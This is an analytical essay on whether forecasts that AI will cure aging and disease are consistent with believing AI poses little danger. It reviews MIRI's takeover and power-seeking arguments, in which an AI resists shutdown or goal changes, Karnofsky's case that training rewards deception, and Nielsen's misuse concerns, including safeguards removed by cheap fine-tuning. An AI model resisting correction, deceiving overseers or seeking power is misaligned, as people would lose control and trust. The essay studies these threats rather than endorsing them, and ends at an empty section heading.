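# Whether Expecting AI to Cure Aging and Disease Is Consistent with Expecting It to Be Safe

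## The two beliefs and the charge that they conflict

Many people who build artificial intelligence (AI) expect it to cure most diseases, slow or reverse aging, and make the world much richer. Some people expect all this and also expect AI to pose little danger to humanity. Critics reply that these two beliefs conflict, because a machine clever enough to work out why bodies age, and how to stop it, would also be clever enough to do enormous damage. They argue that anyone who counts on the cures ought to worry about the machine. Demsas (2026), in *Do we need to build God to cure cancer?*, asks whether we would even want to live alongside an AI powerful enough to cure cancer.

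The charge is that the two beliefs are inconsistent, which is a narrower matter than how large the risk from AI is. Two beliefs can be consistent and both be false. "Danger" here means human extinction, the permanent loss of human control over the future, or mass death. Lost jobs, cheating students and fake photographs are real harms, but an optimist can admit all of them and still believe that AI poses little danger in this sense.

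### What the forecasts promise

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave the fullest version of the promise in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He predicted that AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into the 5 to 10 years after "powerful AI" arrives. He defined powerful AI as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, with all the tools of a person who works remotely, including internet access. It could work alone on a task for days or weeks, order materials and direct experiments. Its owners could run millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, which Amodei called a "country of geniuses in a datacenter."

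The number comes from an argument about what limits progress in biology. Amodei estimates that the field makes perhaps one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things, and that these discoveries arguably drive more than half of its progress. The same few researchers often make them, and they often come later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize that it could edit genes. Amodei infers that cleverness is scarce and that much more of it could raise the rate of discovery at least tenfold. He doubts that the rate could rise a hundredfold, because experiments take time and some must wait for the results of others.

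Amodei derives from this a list of what he calls guesses. AI-driven medicine would prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious disease, cut new cancer cases and cancer deaths by 95% or more, prevent Alzheimer's and cure most mental illness. The human lifespan would double to about 150 years. To support the lifespan guess, he points out that life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 in the twentieth century, and that some drugs lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50%. Neither fact shows that anyone can slow human aging. Most of the twentieth-century gain came from preventing early deaths, as Amodei says.

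He has since repeated the forecast to larger audiences. In September 2026, after Claude found what may be a new mechanism for editing genes, he again gave five to ten years for most diseases (Mion, 2026, *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*). In November he told prospective investors in Anthropic that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade. *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) reports that remark and the response of Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, who called the timeline impossible. The forecast date has hardly changed in two years. The 2024 essay placed the whole list 7 to 12 years ahead on an aggressive schedule, between late 2031 and late 2036, and "less than a decade" from November 2026 also ends in late 2036.

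Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind and shared a Nobel Prize for predicting protein structures, has made a similar forecast. Asked in April 2025 whether AI could end all disease, he replied, "Maybe within the next decade or so, I don't see why not," according to Business Today's *AI could kill all disease in just 10 years* (2025). According to CBS News' *What's next in artificial intelligence according to a tech visionary*, he reasons that designing a drug takes about ten years and billions of dollars on average, and he thinks AI could cut the time to months or even weeks. He also expects "radical abundance," an end to scarcity, and he was still promoting both aims in a February 2026 interview, Fortune's *Google's AI boss made OpenAI issue code red* (2026).

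Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has been vaguer. In *Abundant Intelligence*, a blog post of 23 September 2025, Altman (2025) argued for building more data centers and wrote, "Maybe with 10 gigawatts of compute, AI can figure out how to cure cancer." (Ten gigawatts is the electrical power of about ten large nuclear reactors.) The "maybe" makes this a possibility rather than a forecast. In another post, *Three Observations*, he wrote that people can now imagine a world in which "we cure all diseases," but he gave no date for it.

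None of this has happened yet. Transformer, an online publication about AI, noted in August 2026 that no drug labeled as discovered by AI had reached the market, and quoted Amodei admitting that talk of curing cancer had become a cliché. People who doubt the predicted dates usually point to the pace of experiments and clinical trials. But the charge of inconsistency applies to anyone who expects the cures, whatever date they expect.

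The charge also fits Amodei, Hassabis and Altman poorly, since none of them says that the danger is small. On a World Economic Forum podcast, Amodei promised cures and warned of "immense and grave risks" at almost the same time. Others do play down the danger. Michael Nielsen's essay *ASI existential risk* quotes Andrew Ng, a cofounder of the research group Google Brain, who compared worry about human extinction from AI to worry about overpopulation on Mars. The investor Marc Andreessen comes closer to holding both beliefs. *AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023) argues that AI can improve everything people care about and that people will own and control it. The charge fits him and anyone else who accepts both Amodei's forecast of cures and Ng's reassurance about the danger.

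### Which machine, and which harm

Demsas distinguishes three kinds of AI that people have in mind when they promise a cure. Hassabis often means tools like AlphaFold, DeepMind's program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Greg Brockman of OpenAI has told the story of a man who used ChatGPT to find the people and techniques for a personalized vaccine against his dog's cancer. Amodei, on Demsas's reading, is counting on AI that trains better AI until the result can solve nearly anything.

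AlphaFold is a specialized model, an AI built for one kind of problem. DeepMind trained it on a large, clean collection of protein structures that biologists had worked out by hand, and its output is always a three-dimensional shape. According to Transformer, DeepMind released predicted structures for every protein in the human body in July 2021, whereas half of that work had taken researchers about 50 years. But AlphaFold cannot write an email or plan an experiment. ChatGPT and Claude are general-purpose models, which can work on problems of almost any kind. Developers increasingly run them as agents, systems that choose and carry out a series of actions toward a goal. Amodei's "powerful AI" is by definition a general-purpose agent. He calls it a "virtual biologist" and complains that readers keep mistaking it for a tool that analyzes data.

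The physician Emilia Javorsky, of the Future of Life Institute, thinks the industry profits from blurring this line. On a Center for Humane Technology podcast in May 2026, she said that today's medical gains come from small models that scientists train on carefully chosen data for tasks such as reading mammograms or predicting whether a new compound is toxic. Companies, she said, then offer those gains as evidence for superintelligence, an AI far more able than any human at nearly all intellectual work. Whether or not she is right about the companies' motives, the blur makes the charge hard to assess, because it will seem silly to a reader who pictures AlphaFold but may seem obvious to one who pictures millions of tireless geniuses with internet access.

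Whether the two beliefs conflict also depends on the difference between capability and disposition. A capability is something an AI system is able to do, whether or not it ever does it, and a disposition is what the system tends to do with its capabilities when it has the chance. Any anesthesiologist, good or murderous, has the drugs, knowledge and access to kill every patient on the day's list. Patients accept anesthesia anyway because they have good reason to trust the disposition of anesthesiologists, and because colleagues, alarms and courts act as safeguards.

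People can cause harm with an AI that does what they ask (misuse), or an AI can cause harm by pursuing aims its makers did not intend and cannot correct (loss of control). When CBS News asked Hassabis about his fears, he named both bad actors using AI for harmful ends and the difficulty of controlling systems as they grow more autonomous. Only loss of control requires a bad disposition in the AI, since misuse can happen when an AI simply obeys a malicious user. So proving that an AI had no harmful aims of its own would at most rule out loss of control. The risk of misuse would still depend on who can use the AI, what it will refuse to do, and how well the rest of society can defend itself.

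### Three claims that cannot all be true

With those distinctions in hand, the charge comes to three claims:

1. People will build an AI able to find cures for most disease and aging.
2. An AI able to find those cures would also be able, and likely enough, to cause a catastrophe.
3. AI will pose little danger.

The second claim, the linking premise, ties the cures to the harm. If the first two claims are true, people will build something likely enough to cause a catastrophe that the third is false. Any two of the three are consistent, however, and some people hold each pair. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accept the first two. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they grant that such an AI could solve cancer and the diseases of aging, but they expect a reckless rush toward it to kill everyone. A skeptic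 who thinks no such AI is coming can accept the last two. The optimist accepts the first and third, and so has to reject the linking premise.

Without that premise there is no contradiction. "People will build an AI able to cure aging" does not logically imply that "AI will pose little danger" is false. Adding the weaker premise that the AI would be able to cause a catastrophe does not create a contradiction either, because it leaves open how likely the AI is to cause one. All three claims can be true, just as a hospital can be safe even though every anesthesiologist in it is able to kill. Critics who argue only that an AI that could cure aging could also wipe out humanity have shown a capability, but they still need an argument about the AI's disposition or its misuse.

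The word "dangerous" can obscure this gap because it can mean that a thing could do great harm, as with a loaded gun in a locked safe, or that it probably will. In the first sense, an AI able to cause a catastrophe is dangerous by definition, and the optimist is wrong to call it safe. But the optimist believes that AI probably won't do great harm, so the argument has to address how likely that harm is.

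Rejecting the linking premise helps the optimist less than it may seem, because it means asserting that an AI with these abilities either could not cause a catastrophe or very probably would not, in anyone's hands. Nobody has any experience with a country of geniuses in a datacenter, whereas hospitals have long experience with anesthesiologists. The second claim also depends heavily on the phrase "likely enough", and numbers show how much.

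### The charge in probabilities

Let K be the event that people build an AI able to find the cures, D the event that this AI is able to cause a catastrophe, and H the event that AI does cause one, all within the same period. The chance that all three happen is the chance of K, times the chance of D if K happens, times the chance of H if both K and D happen. Since H could also come about in other ways, its total probability is at least that product:

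P(H) ≥ P(K) × P(D given K) × P(H given K and D)

Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance of such an AI, a 90% chance that it would be able to cause a catastrophe, and a 10% chance that it would cause one if able. This person is committed to a risk of at least 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.054, or 5.4%. These figures are only an illustration, and readers can substitute their own.

The calculation also works in reverse. Suppose someone holds that P(K) is 0.6 and that P(H) is at most 1%, which is one reasonable reading of "little danger." Then the product of the other two factors can be at most 0.01 / 0.6, or about 1.7%. If the AI is 90% likely to be able to cause a catastrophe, the chance that it then does so, or that somebody uses it to do so, must be below 2%. If that chance is 10%, the AI must be at least 83% likely to be incapable of causing a catastrophe. The true limit is lower than 1.7%,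 because the 1% must also cover other routes to catastrophe, such as an AI that cures nobody but helps someone build a weapon.

The limit tightens as confidence in the cures rises:

| P(K), the chance that people build an AI able to find the cures | Highest product of the other two factors if P(H) is at most 1% | Highest P(H given K and D) if P(D given K) is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.1% | 1.2% |
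| 0.6 | 1.7% | 1.9% |
| 0.3 | 3.3% | 3.7% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 11% |

The last row gives a skeptic's figures. Someone who gives the cure-finding AI only a 10% chance can think it would almost certainly be capable of catastrophe, put the chance of disaster at 10% if it is, and still put the overall risk by this route below 1%. The charge is therefore aimed at the people who are most confident of the cures. It also depends on what they count as "little danger". Someone who would use that phrase for a 6% chance of catastrophe can accept all three of the original figures without contradiction, though not many people would.

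Replies to the charge lower different factors. If specialized models could find the cures, P(D given K) falls, since a program that only predicts protein shapes is unlikely to be able to cause a catastrophe by itself. An AI that answers questions but has no goals of its own might still know how to do harm, so this reply lowers P(H given K and D) instead, and only the part due to loss of control. Those who expect AI to remain an ordinary technology under human control mostly lower that last factor too. Some of them also lower P(D given K), because they think intelligence alone does not give anyone the power to act. The reply that AI is dangerous but its makers can make it safe lowers only the last factor. People who say the cures are worth the risk need not lower any factor, but they give up the third claim, and with it the belief the charge was aimed at. Doubts about the cures lower P(K),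 but an optimist cannot rely on them without giving up the first belief.

All of this assumes that K refers to the same machine throughout, but in practice people switch between machines. They can easily reach 0.6 for P(K) while thinking of Amodei's virtual biologists, then set P(D given K) near zero while thinking of AlphaFold. Anyone who bases the second figure on AlphaFold has to base the first on it too, and the probability that AlphaFold and similar tools will cure most disease and aging without help from something more general may well be lower than 0.6. Critics can make the reverse mistake if they take the success of specialized tools as a sign that the cures are near, then reason about the dangers of a superintelligence.

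### What a forecast of cures already assumes

So far K has stood for an AI *able* to find the cures. Most of the forecasts are that the cures will actually arrive, which implies a belief about safety, because nobody gets cured if a catastrophe kills everyone first. (An AI that had taken permanent control might in theory cure people anyway, but none of the three executives is promising that.) The cures arriving and a catastrophe coming first cannot both happen, so their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. Someone who gives the cures a 60% chance of arriving has to put the chance of an earlier catastrophe at 40% or less, and someone who gives them 95% has to put it at 5% or less.

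This answers much of the charge as people usually make it. An optimist who expects to see the cures also expects, at least implicitly, that no disaster will come first, so the forecast already accounts for that possibility. Yudkowsky and Soares agree with Amodei that a sufficiently advanced AI could do the biology, but they disagree with him about what such an AI would do, so they expect a rushed attempt to end in extinction instead of cures.

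Amodei makes his forecast conditional on avoiding AI's risks. *Machines of Loving Grace* describes a world in which "everything goes right," and he treats the benefits as close to inevitable "unless the risks derail everything." He writes that an aligned AI, one whose aims match what its makers and users intend, would not want to break laws or harm people to reach a cure faster. If the AI is unaligned, he adds, the discussion returns to risk. Two years later he qualified his promise to investors with "if we do this right." Altman's post *The Gentle Singularity* similarly suggests solving the alignment problem first, and only then making superintelligence cheap and widely available.

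A forecast with such a condition attached is consistent with almost any level of danger, because it does not give the chance that the condition will hold. Amodei could think that things will go right with a probability of 95%, or of 55%, and write the same essay. A reader who forgets the condition mistakes an assumption for a finding and starts to treat the promise of cures as evidence that AI is safe. That reasoning is circular, because the promise depends on assuming that things will go right. Even the 60% forecaster, who keeps the condition and estimates its probability, could put the chance of a catastrophe before the cures as high as 40%. That is far above 1%, and the forecast sets no limit on the chance of a catastrophe after the cures.

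The optimist's two beliefs can therefore be consistent, and the dispute is over what justifies expecting that no catastrophe will come first. The justification might be the kind of AI that finds the cures, the people and institutions that control it, or the dispositions its makers manage to give it.

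## The case that an AI able to cure aging would be dangerous

Anyone who defends the linking premise has to show that an AI able to end aging could also cause a catastrophe and would be likely enough to do so. Some of the most detailed attempts concern loss of control and come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the California nonprofit where Yudkowsky and Soares work. Michael Nielsen, a physicist by training, has made a separate case about misuse.

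### The danger in the plan

In MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (April 2023), Rob Bensinger argues that the danger of AI comes from plans. He defines a plan as any sequence of actions that pushes the world into a state that is hard enough to reach. He rejects the assumption that an AI is dangerous only if it becomes conscious, resents its makers and wants to survive.

Bensinger asks readers to imagine drawing a plan at random from all the plans that anyone could write in a formal language. (He weights the draw by length, presumably so that short plans come up more often.) Readers know only that carrying out the plan would achieve some technical feat beyond human ability, such as a fast-running software emulation of a whole human brain. Then someone presses a button to carry it out. Bensinger thinks this would very probably kill everyone.

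One reason to think an AI able to cure aging would be dangerous is that curing aging takes enough knowledge and technology to do many dangerous things. Even a plan designed without malice is also more likely to work if it includes steps for gathering resources and removing threats, and humans are both. The AI could use the matter and energy in our bodies, food, water and sunlight for its project, and we might threaten its plan by building a rival AI with a different one.

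Philosophers use the term "instrumental convergence" for the thesis that gaining resources and removing obstacles helps with almost any goal, so plans for very different goals tend to include both. For example, more money and fewer lawsuits would help both a campaign to save the whales and an attempt to corner the silver market.

To illustrate the random draw with made-up numbers, suppose that 10,000 plans aim at some feat, and that 1,000 of them include seizing resources and disabling anyone who might interfere. If the feat is so hard that only 10% of those plans and 0.1% of the other 9,000 succeed, then 100 of the 109 successful plans, or 92%, involve a seizure. If the feat is easy, with success rates of 50% and 45%, the figure is 11%, barely above the 10% among all the plans. The share of successful plans that are dangerous therefore depends heavily on how much a seizure improves the odds.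 Bensinger gives no figures, but his claim that the "vast majority" of plans for very hard goals are dangerous can be true only if a seizure improves the odds a great deal.

He does not discuss aging, but his argument is easy to apply to it. To illustrate, a random plan about which we know only that it would end human aging would require detailed knowledge of how human tissue fails and some way of altering cells throughout a living body, either of which could also do harm. It would also require laboratories, computers, money and many experimental subjects. Regulators, rival companies and governments could all stop the work halfway, so a plan that took over the laboratories and neutralized the regulators might finish more often than one that waited for permission. Aging does differ from brain emulation in one respect. If "end aging" means that people go on living without growing old, a plan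 that kills everyone fails, though it would succeed if the phrase means only that nobody ages any more. But even under the first meaning, a plan that cured people would succeed and still be a catastrophe if it permanently took away their control over the future.

A plan does harm only if it is carried out, so MIRI also needs a reason to think that an AI would act on one. MIRI's *The Problem* argues that solving problems over a long time horizon is essentially the same thing as goal-oriented behavior, because anyone who finishes a long project has to foresee obstacles, adapt to them and keep going. Its example is Stockfish, a chess program that has no feelings about chess but keeps trying to win and changes its tactics when an opponent blocks them. MIRI expects a highly capable AI with a long-term goal to treat people who get in its way as obstacles. Even without an instinct for self-preservation,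 it would try to prevent people from shutting it down or giving it a new goal, because either would interfere with its current goal. On this view, an AI persistent enough to continue a research project after a hundred failed experiments would also persist when people tried to stop it. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments respond soon and aggressively.

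### Red cars and blue cars

In September 2021 Yudkowsky debated these ideas on Discord with Richard Ngo, a more hopeful AI safety researcher. They discussed whether an AI could do enough useful research to protect the world from more dangerous AI without being dangerous itself. Although they weren't discussing medicine, anyone hoping for cures from AI faces the same question of how much science an AI can do before it becomes a threat.

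Ngo proposed that people could build an AI that understands the world much better than they do but is much less of an agent. He reasoned that a system that has mainly learned to make predictions would lack many of the mental processes people use to pursue goals. He pointed to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which could do various reasoning tasks without behaving much like an agent.

Yudkowsky replied that nobody can build a system that is very good at driving red cars but unable to drive blue ones just by leaving blue cars out of its training, because the two tasks have too much in common. He thinks the same is true of difficult science and taking over the world. Both involve searching through possible actions for the ones that lead to a particular result, and an AI that gets good at this search for one purpose will be close to being able to do it for the other. He said that someone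 with enough understanding could build a system that drives only red cars, but that the first good driver of red cars to come out of ordinary training is liable to drive blue ones as well.

This comparison is about capability, so it supports only half of the linking premise. It gives a reason to think that a cure-finding AI could cause a catastrophe, but not that it would. Yudkowsky himself noted that one could ask for a system that is able to drive blue cars but refuses to. He doubts that anyone is on course to instill that disposition reliably, but the comparison does not show that he is right.

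Ngo then argued from evolution that it should be significantly easier to build an AI that is Einstein-level at science than one that is Einstein-level at conquest. Natural selection has done very little to make human brains good at science, he said, but it rewarded ancestors who could take over the tribe. Yudkowsky agreed in a broad sense, but replied that until people know what the two abilities have in common, they will keep overestimating how much easier the science is and how far they can push it without also getting the conquest. He pointed out that our ancestors prospered by chipping handaxes and scheming against each other, and the same brains turned out to be able to build nuclear power plants.

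But Ngo pointed out that ignorance can mislead people in the other direction too, because those who don't know how various abilities work tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed and gave an example: someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears would be too quick to assume that any mind able to see could also hear. The two biases point in opposite directions, and there was no measurement of either. Yudkowsky said several times that he did not know how to convey the deeper theory behind his confidence, and that people might need to work through exercises to grasp it. Readers who have not done the exercises can reasonably give the theory less weight than he does.

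The two men came closest on mathematics. Yudkowsky conceded that a "shallow" mind, one that had memorized an enormous number of patterns and could search very deeply among them, might prove a theorem somewhat beyond human reach without ever thinking as generally as people do. He thought that a superhuman theorem-prover that was not an agent would plausibly be a lot easier to build than a safe AI for other world-saving work. Ngo, for his part, treated theorem-proving as the clearer case and recognized why science might be harder. A computer can check a proof, but people have to understand and judge a scientific result, and science takes a lot of knowledge about the real world. (AI has since proved several famous conjectures, although general-purpose models did much of that work, not the narrow prover that Yudkowsky had in mind.)

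Yudkowsky added that scientists also have to design experiments, which means looking for actions that will have particular effects. He guessed that an AI that only analyzed other people's data would be more dangerous than a theorem-prover but perhaps less dangerous than an active experimenter. Research on aging belongs at the risky end of that scale, since someone has to intervene in living bodies and observe the results.

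Ngo also asked about an AI that writes plans for hypothetical situations and never carries them out. Yudkowsky thought it would be somewhat safer, if anyone could build it, but said that the same AI would be planning for the real world if someone described the real world to it as the hypothetical situation. Ngo then asked whether training could get an AI to spend 99% of its effort on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky answered that 1% would be lethal if the AI were designing molecular machines and spent that 1% on how to kill its operators.

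### Do trained systems resemble random plans?

Developers build AI by training language models to imitate a vast amount of human writing and then rewarding the behavior they like, not by drawing plans at random. Bensinger claims only that current methods are on track to produce systems that resemble random plans more than they resemble the plans of a civilization of John von Neumanns (the mathematician, standing in for human brilliance). He admits in a footnote that neither is a good approximation. He argues that people trust plans because the ones they encounter are either weak or made by human brains, which have a lot in common. AI systems don't have human brains, and he doesn't expect them to stay weak.

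Training on human writing could make an AI's aims more humanlike, but it doesn't guarantee this. As Bensinger points out, a system can get good at predicting people without becoming like them, just as a weather model is nothing like a cloud. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who is also pessimistic, gives imitation more credit. In *Foom & Doom 2* he argues that it is why developers can so easily get today's language models to behave helpfully and honestly. But he expects future AI to depend on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn a high score. He thinks such an AI would treat people as one more complex mechanism to exploit.

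If Byrnes is right, the risk depends heavily on which kind of training produces the cures. An optimist who expects them from systems much like today's chatbots has a reason for confidence that even Byrnes accepts, but that reason doesn't extend to whatever kind of AI comes next. The boundary between the two is already blurred, because developers now add a good deal of reinforcement learning to models first trained to imitate text. MIRI notes that OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model that does more long-term planning than its predecessors, also acts more tenaciously.

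Holden Karnofsky's *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity* argues for dangerous aims without the random draw. Karnofsky says the people who reward an AI are sometimes misinformed or confused, so they will sometimes penalize it for telling them the truth and reward it for deceiving them. Over many rounds, this could teach the AI to care about how its work looks to them. This argument is stronger than Bensinger's because it describes an error that developers can make. But the results it predicts might be much milder than extinction, and it would take further argument to show that an AI that learned to flatter people would also try to overthrow them.

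### One vast plan or many small steps

Medicine seldom advances through a single enormous scheme like the random plan. One group finds a target in the cell, another tests a compound in mice, a company recruits volunteers, and a regulator reviews the results. Amodei's forecast also relies on a long series of discoveries, some of which depend on earlier ones. If ending aging takes ten thousand modest steps and a competent person can check each one, no step is a superhuman feat, and Bensinger's argument does not apply to any of them.

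Soares, who moderated the debate, addressed this objection in his notes. He wrote that a group of people and AIs who revise their approach as they go are still carrying out a plan in the relevant sense, provided they succeed, even if no single document sets it out. To reach a distant and difficult goal, they need ways of getting back on course whenever something goes wrong. Soares compared this to a laser that has to refocus in fog and find its way around mirrors to hit a small target. Shutting the AI down corresponds to the fog, and changing its goals to the mirrors. Developers therefore want an AI that can overcome every disturbance except the ones they cause themselves, which Soares considers a very unnatural thing to ask.

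He is right that a project divided into steps can still have an aim, but the AI doesn't need to have that aim. Doctors, patients, companies and regulators already steer medicine toward cures, although none of them holds the whole plan, and they can change their minds. If AI systems handled the individual steps and people kept steering, the project could succeed without any AI having a long-range aim.

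The boldest forecasts leave people with less and less control. A million copies of an AI, each thinking at ten times human speed, would do the mental work of ten million people. Human reviewers could not follow it all, so they would have to rely on other AIs to do most of the checking. Ngo suggested that an AI trained only on experiments lasting hours or days might lose track of what it was doing over a month, which would naturally limit its independence. But Amodei's definition of powerful AI already includes working alone for days or weeks. Optimists could keep the steps small and have people check them, but cures would then come more slowly than they would from a "country of geniuses" working at full speed.

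In a later conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed whether an AI could do science by shallow thinking alone. Yudkowsky said he would be surprised if an AI could be a skillful scientist by having 10,000 shallow thoughts a minute instead of one deep thought an hour, though he couldn't absolutely rule it out. He said AlphaFold lacks both the new concepts that advanced molecular engineering would require and the machinery to invent them. Ngo found this fairly persuasive, but he expected people to find increasingly clever ways to get more work out of narrow systems.

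Yudkowsky also doubted that a larger model built like GPT-3 would ever write correct scientific papers. If one did, he would suspect that it had been trained until it was no longer shallow enough to be safe. Language models have since become useful in research, as Claude's possible discovery of a new gene-editing mechanism suggests, but this does not settle the dispute. Ngo could take it as evidence that shallow thinking can accomplish a lot, while Yudkowsky could conclude that the models' thinking is no longer shallow. Amodei's account of biology supports Yudkowsky's view more than the hope that shallow thinking will be enough for science. If progress depends on rare discoveries like CRISPR that open up new methods, an AI that speeds up those discoveries has to do more than recombine familiar patterns.

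### From useful power to catastrophe

Instrumental convergence has philosophical critics too. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that its defenders conflate three claims. Goal Realization is the claim that power would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that the agent will pursue power, and Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is the claim that it will pursue so much power that humanity permanently loses control. The first may be true, but it does not imply the second, still less the third, and only the third would support a forecast of catastrophe. Thorstad writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

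The usual answer is that a misaligned AI would have no such scruples. Thorstad expects some misalignment but thinks much of it would be harmless, such as an AI caring slightly too much about people drinking green tea. To cause a catastrophe, an AI would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or care so much about something else that nothing could outweigh it. Training does go wrong in smaller ways. In one experiment, an AI that had learned to open chests with keys came to value the keys themselves, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. But Thorstad points out that many such examples involve very simple systems, and he finds none that comes close to the failure the argument requires.

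In a 2019 book, the computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined asking a superintelligence to cure cancer as quickly as possible. In his scenario, it gives every living person tumors within weeks, because that is the fastest way to run the trials. Thorstad proposed this plan to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he describes as far from the best. It refused and replied that its aim would be to save lives without causing unnecessary harm. Thorstad infers that an AI with this much moral understanding is much less likely to take a careless instruction literally.

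The exchange is evidence against the idea that a superintelligence would fail to understand what people meant. It is weaker evidence about what an AI would do if it had the power to act, since GPT-4o was only answering a question. As MIRI says, an AI can pass an ethics test without having human values, just as a murderous anesthesiologist could. Byrnes expects overly literal AI to become a serious problem again, because engineers write the scoring rules for reinforcement learning in code rather than ordinary language.

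Other researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI would tend to seek power. The best-known result, which Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021, works by counting. Suppose that an AI can either shut down or enter a room from which it can reach either of two other end states, and that the three end states carry rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order. Shutting down earns the most in two of the six possible orders, and entering the room is better in the other four. If the room led to 99 end states, shutting down would be best in only one of every hundred orders. Turner and colleagues proved a much more general version, in which "most" ways of assigning rewards favor keeping more options open. They conjectured that the best strategies would tend to involve accumulating resources at the expense of everyone else.

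Thorstad replies by replacing the shutdown state with what he calls Dreamland, a large network of states in which the AI does something harmless, such as counting sheep, and which it can never leave. If Dreamland has 200 states and the room has 99, most ways of assigning the rewards will send the AI to Dreamland. Either engineers have found an easy solution to power-seeking AI, or a sensible AI would see that Dreamland's states are much alike and give little weight to how many there are. Thorstad has sympathy for the second answer but notes that it gives up on this kind of counting as a guide to what an AI will do.

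Thorstad makes the same point with an everyday example. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. He could also blackmail or murder her, but having those extra options does not make him any more likely to commit a crime. The same objection applies to Bensinger's random draw and to *The problem* (2025), the version of MIRI's text on the forum LessWrong, which asserts that most of the goals a superintelligence could have would be very bad for people. Training does not pick a goal at random, so the number of bad goals is weak evidence of how likely a bad one is. A commenter on LessWrong objected instead that MIRI relies too heavily on AI improving very fast. The commenter thought that three years of working with nearly human-level AI would make it far harder to judge whether a takeover was likely.

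Thorstad shows that these arguments do not establish that a capable AI would probably seize control. Many optimists need a stronger conclusion. On the earlier figures, someone fairly confident of the cures has to put the chance that a capable AI causes a catastrophe below about 2%. Showing that an argument for a high probability fails does not justify such a low one, and a reader who finds both sides inconclusive has little reason to go that low.

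### An obedient AI in the wrong hands

Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, argues that the fundamental issue is the power a superintelligence would give its user or itself. Even a perfectly obedient one, with no aims of its own, could do enormous damage on behalf of Vladimir Putin or Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese doomsday cult that made and used nerve gas in the 1990s. Nielsen therefore thinks it is a mistake to conclude that AI will be fine because a machine takeover seems far-fetched.

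He reasons that a deeper understanding of nature leads to more powerful technology, which lets individuals and small groups do more good and more harm. Eventually someone may discover what he calls a recipe for ruin, a set of simple, inexpensive instructions that a small group with ordinary education and resources could follow to do catastrophic damage. Nobody knows of such a recipe today. But a superintelligence could greatly speed up science, and so could lead to the discovery of one sooner, even if nobody was looking for it.

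Cures for aging and disease would depend on a deeper understanding of reality, which Nielsen calls "intrinsically dual use" in *ASI existential risk*, meaning that it can be used to help or to harm. His main example is quantum mechanics, which helped to produce much of modern molecular biology, medicine and electronics, but also nuclear weapons. He doesn't think that people could have had the benefits without the bombs. John von Neumann made the same point in a 1955 essay, writing that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together for anyone to separate "the lions from the lambs".

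The nuclear example also shows that knowledge is not always enough to build a weapon. Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, believed there was a way to make a bomb that was so simple he refused to describe it. His remarks prompted at least two people to work out plausible designs. As far as Nielsen knows, nobody has built one, perhaps because the nuclear material is hard to get. An AI that only answered questions would leave barriers like that in place. Amodei's virtual biologist, which can order materials and direct experiments, would give its user practical help as well as knowledge.

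Nielsen admits that his belief in undiscovered recipes for ruin rests partly on intuition. He suspects that physicists and chemists find the idea more natural than economists do because they have a better sense of how much potential is hidden in matter. Two historical cases give his view some support. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, predicted that the atomic bomb would never go off. In 1954 the designers of an American hydrogen bomb expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15, and *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) opens with this case. Both cases show that experts can badly underestimate a weapon, but they are weaker evidence that a small group could build something comparable, because both weapons took the resources of a government.

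Nielsen explains why a more specific argument would be hard to give. If people can already describe a route to catastrophe, finding it did not take a superintelligence, and anyone who works out a convincing route has good reason not to publish it. These reasons are fair, but they leave readers with little evidence for judging the most important step in his argument.

There is better evidence that some people would use such a recipe. The cult Aum Shinrikyo had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, many of them well educated and some with scientific expertise. Its leaders moved from predicting the apocalypse to trying to start it. The police found enough sarin to kill over four million people, according to the historian Charles Townshend, but the cult's attacks killed only dozens. Nielsen worries in part that AI would give such groups the competence they have so far lacked.

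Nielsen grants that today's leading chatbots refuse dangerous requests with some success, but he doubts that this will last. Armies and some open-source developers will not want a model that withholds dangerous truths. Removing the safeguards may also be cheap. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that a few hundred dollars' worth of further training made one openly available model far more helpful with dangerous biology. Safeguards on one company's AI also don't prevent the misuse of another developer's. So even optimists who put the chance of loss of control at zero still have to keep the combined risk from every kind of misuse, by governments as well as cults, under the same limit of about 2%.

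Slow experiments might delay a recipe for ruin, although Nielsen expects a superintelligence to remove many such bottlenecks. Any that remained would also delay a cure for aging.

Nielsen thinks the best skeptical reply is that the rest of society can guard against the dangers. Governments can restrict dangerous equipment, companies can screen orders for genetic material, and the police can watch for plots, all with help from AI. He expects this to work well in the short term, as it has for thousands of earlier inventions, but fears that a superintelligence would eventually produce new dangers faster than institutions could respond. The order of discovery also matters, because a defense such as a missile shield is worth much more if it comes before the weapon. Medicine could be one such defense, since an AI that can prevent nearly all natural infections could probably help against an engineered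 one too. But the attackers would only have to start an outbreak, while the defenders would have to make a treatment and get it to billions of people.

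## The reply that specialized or goal-free systems could find the cures

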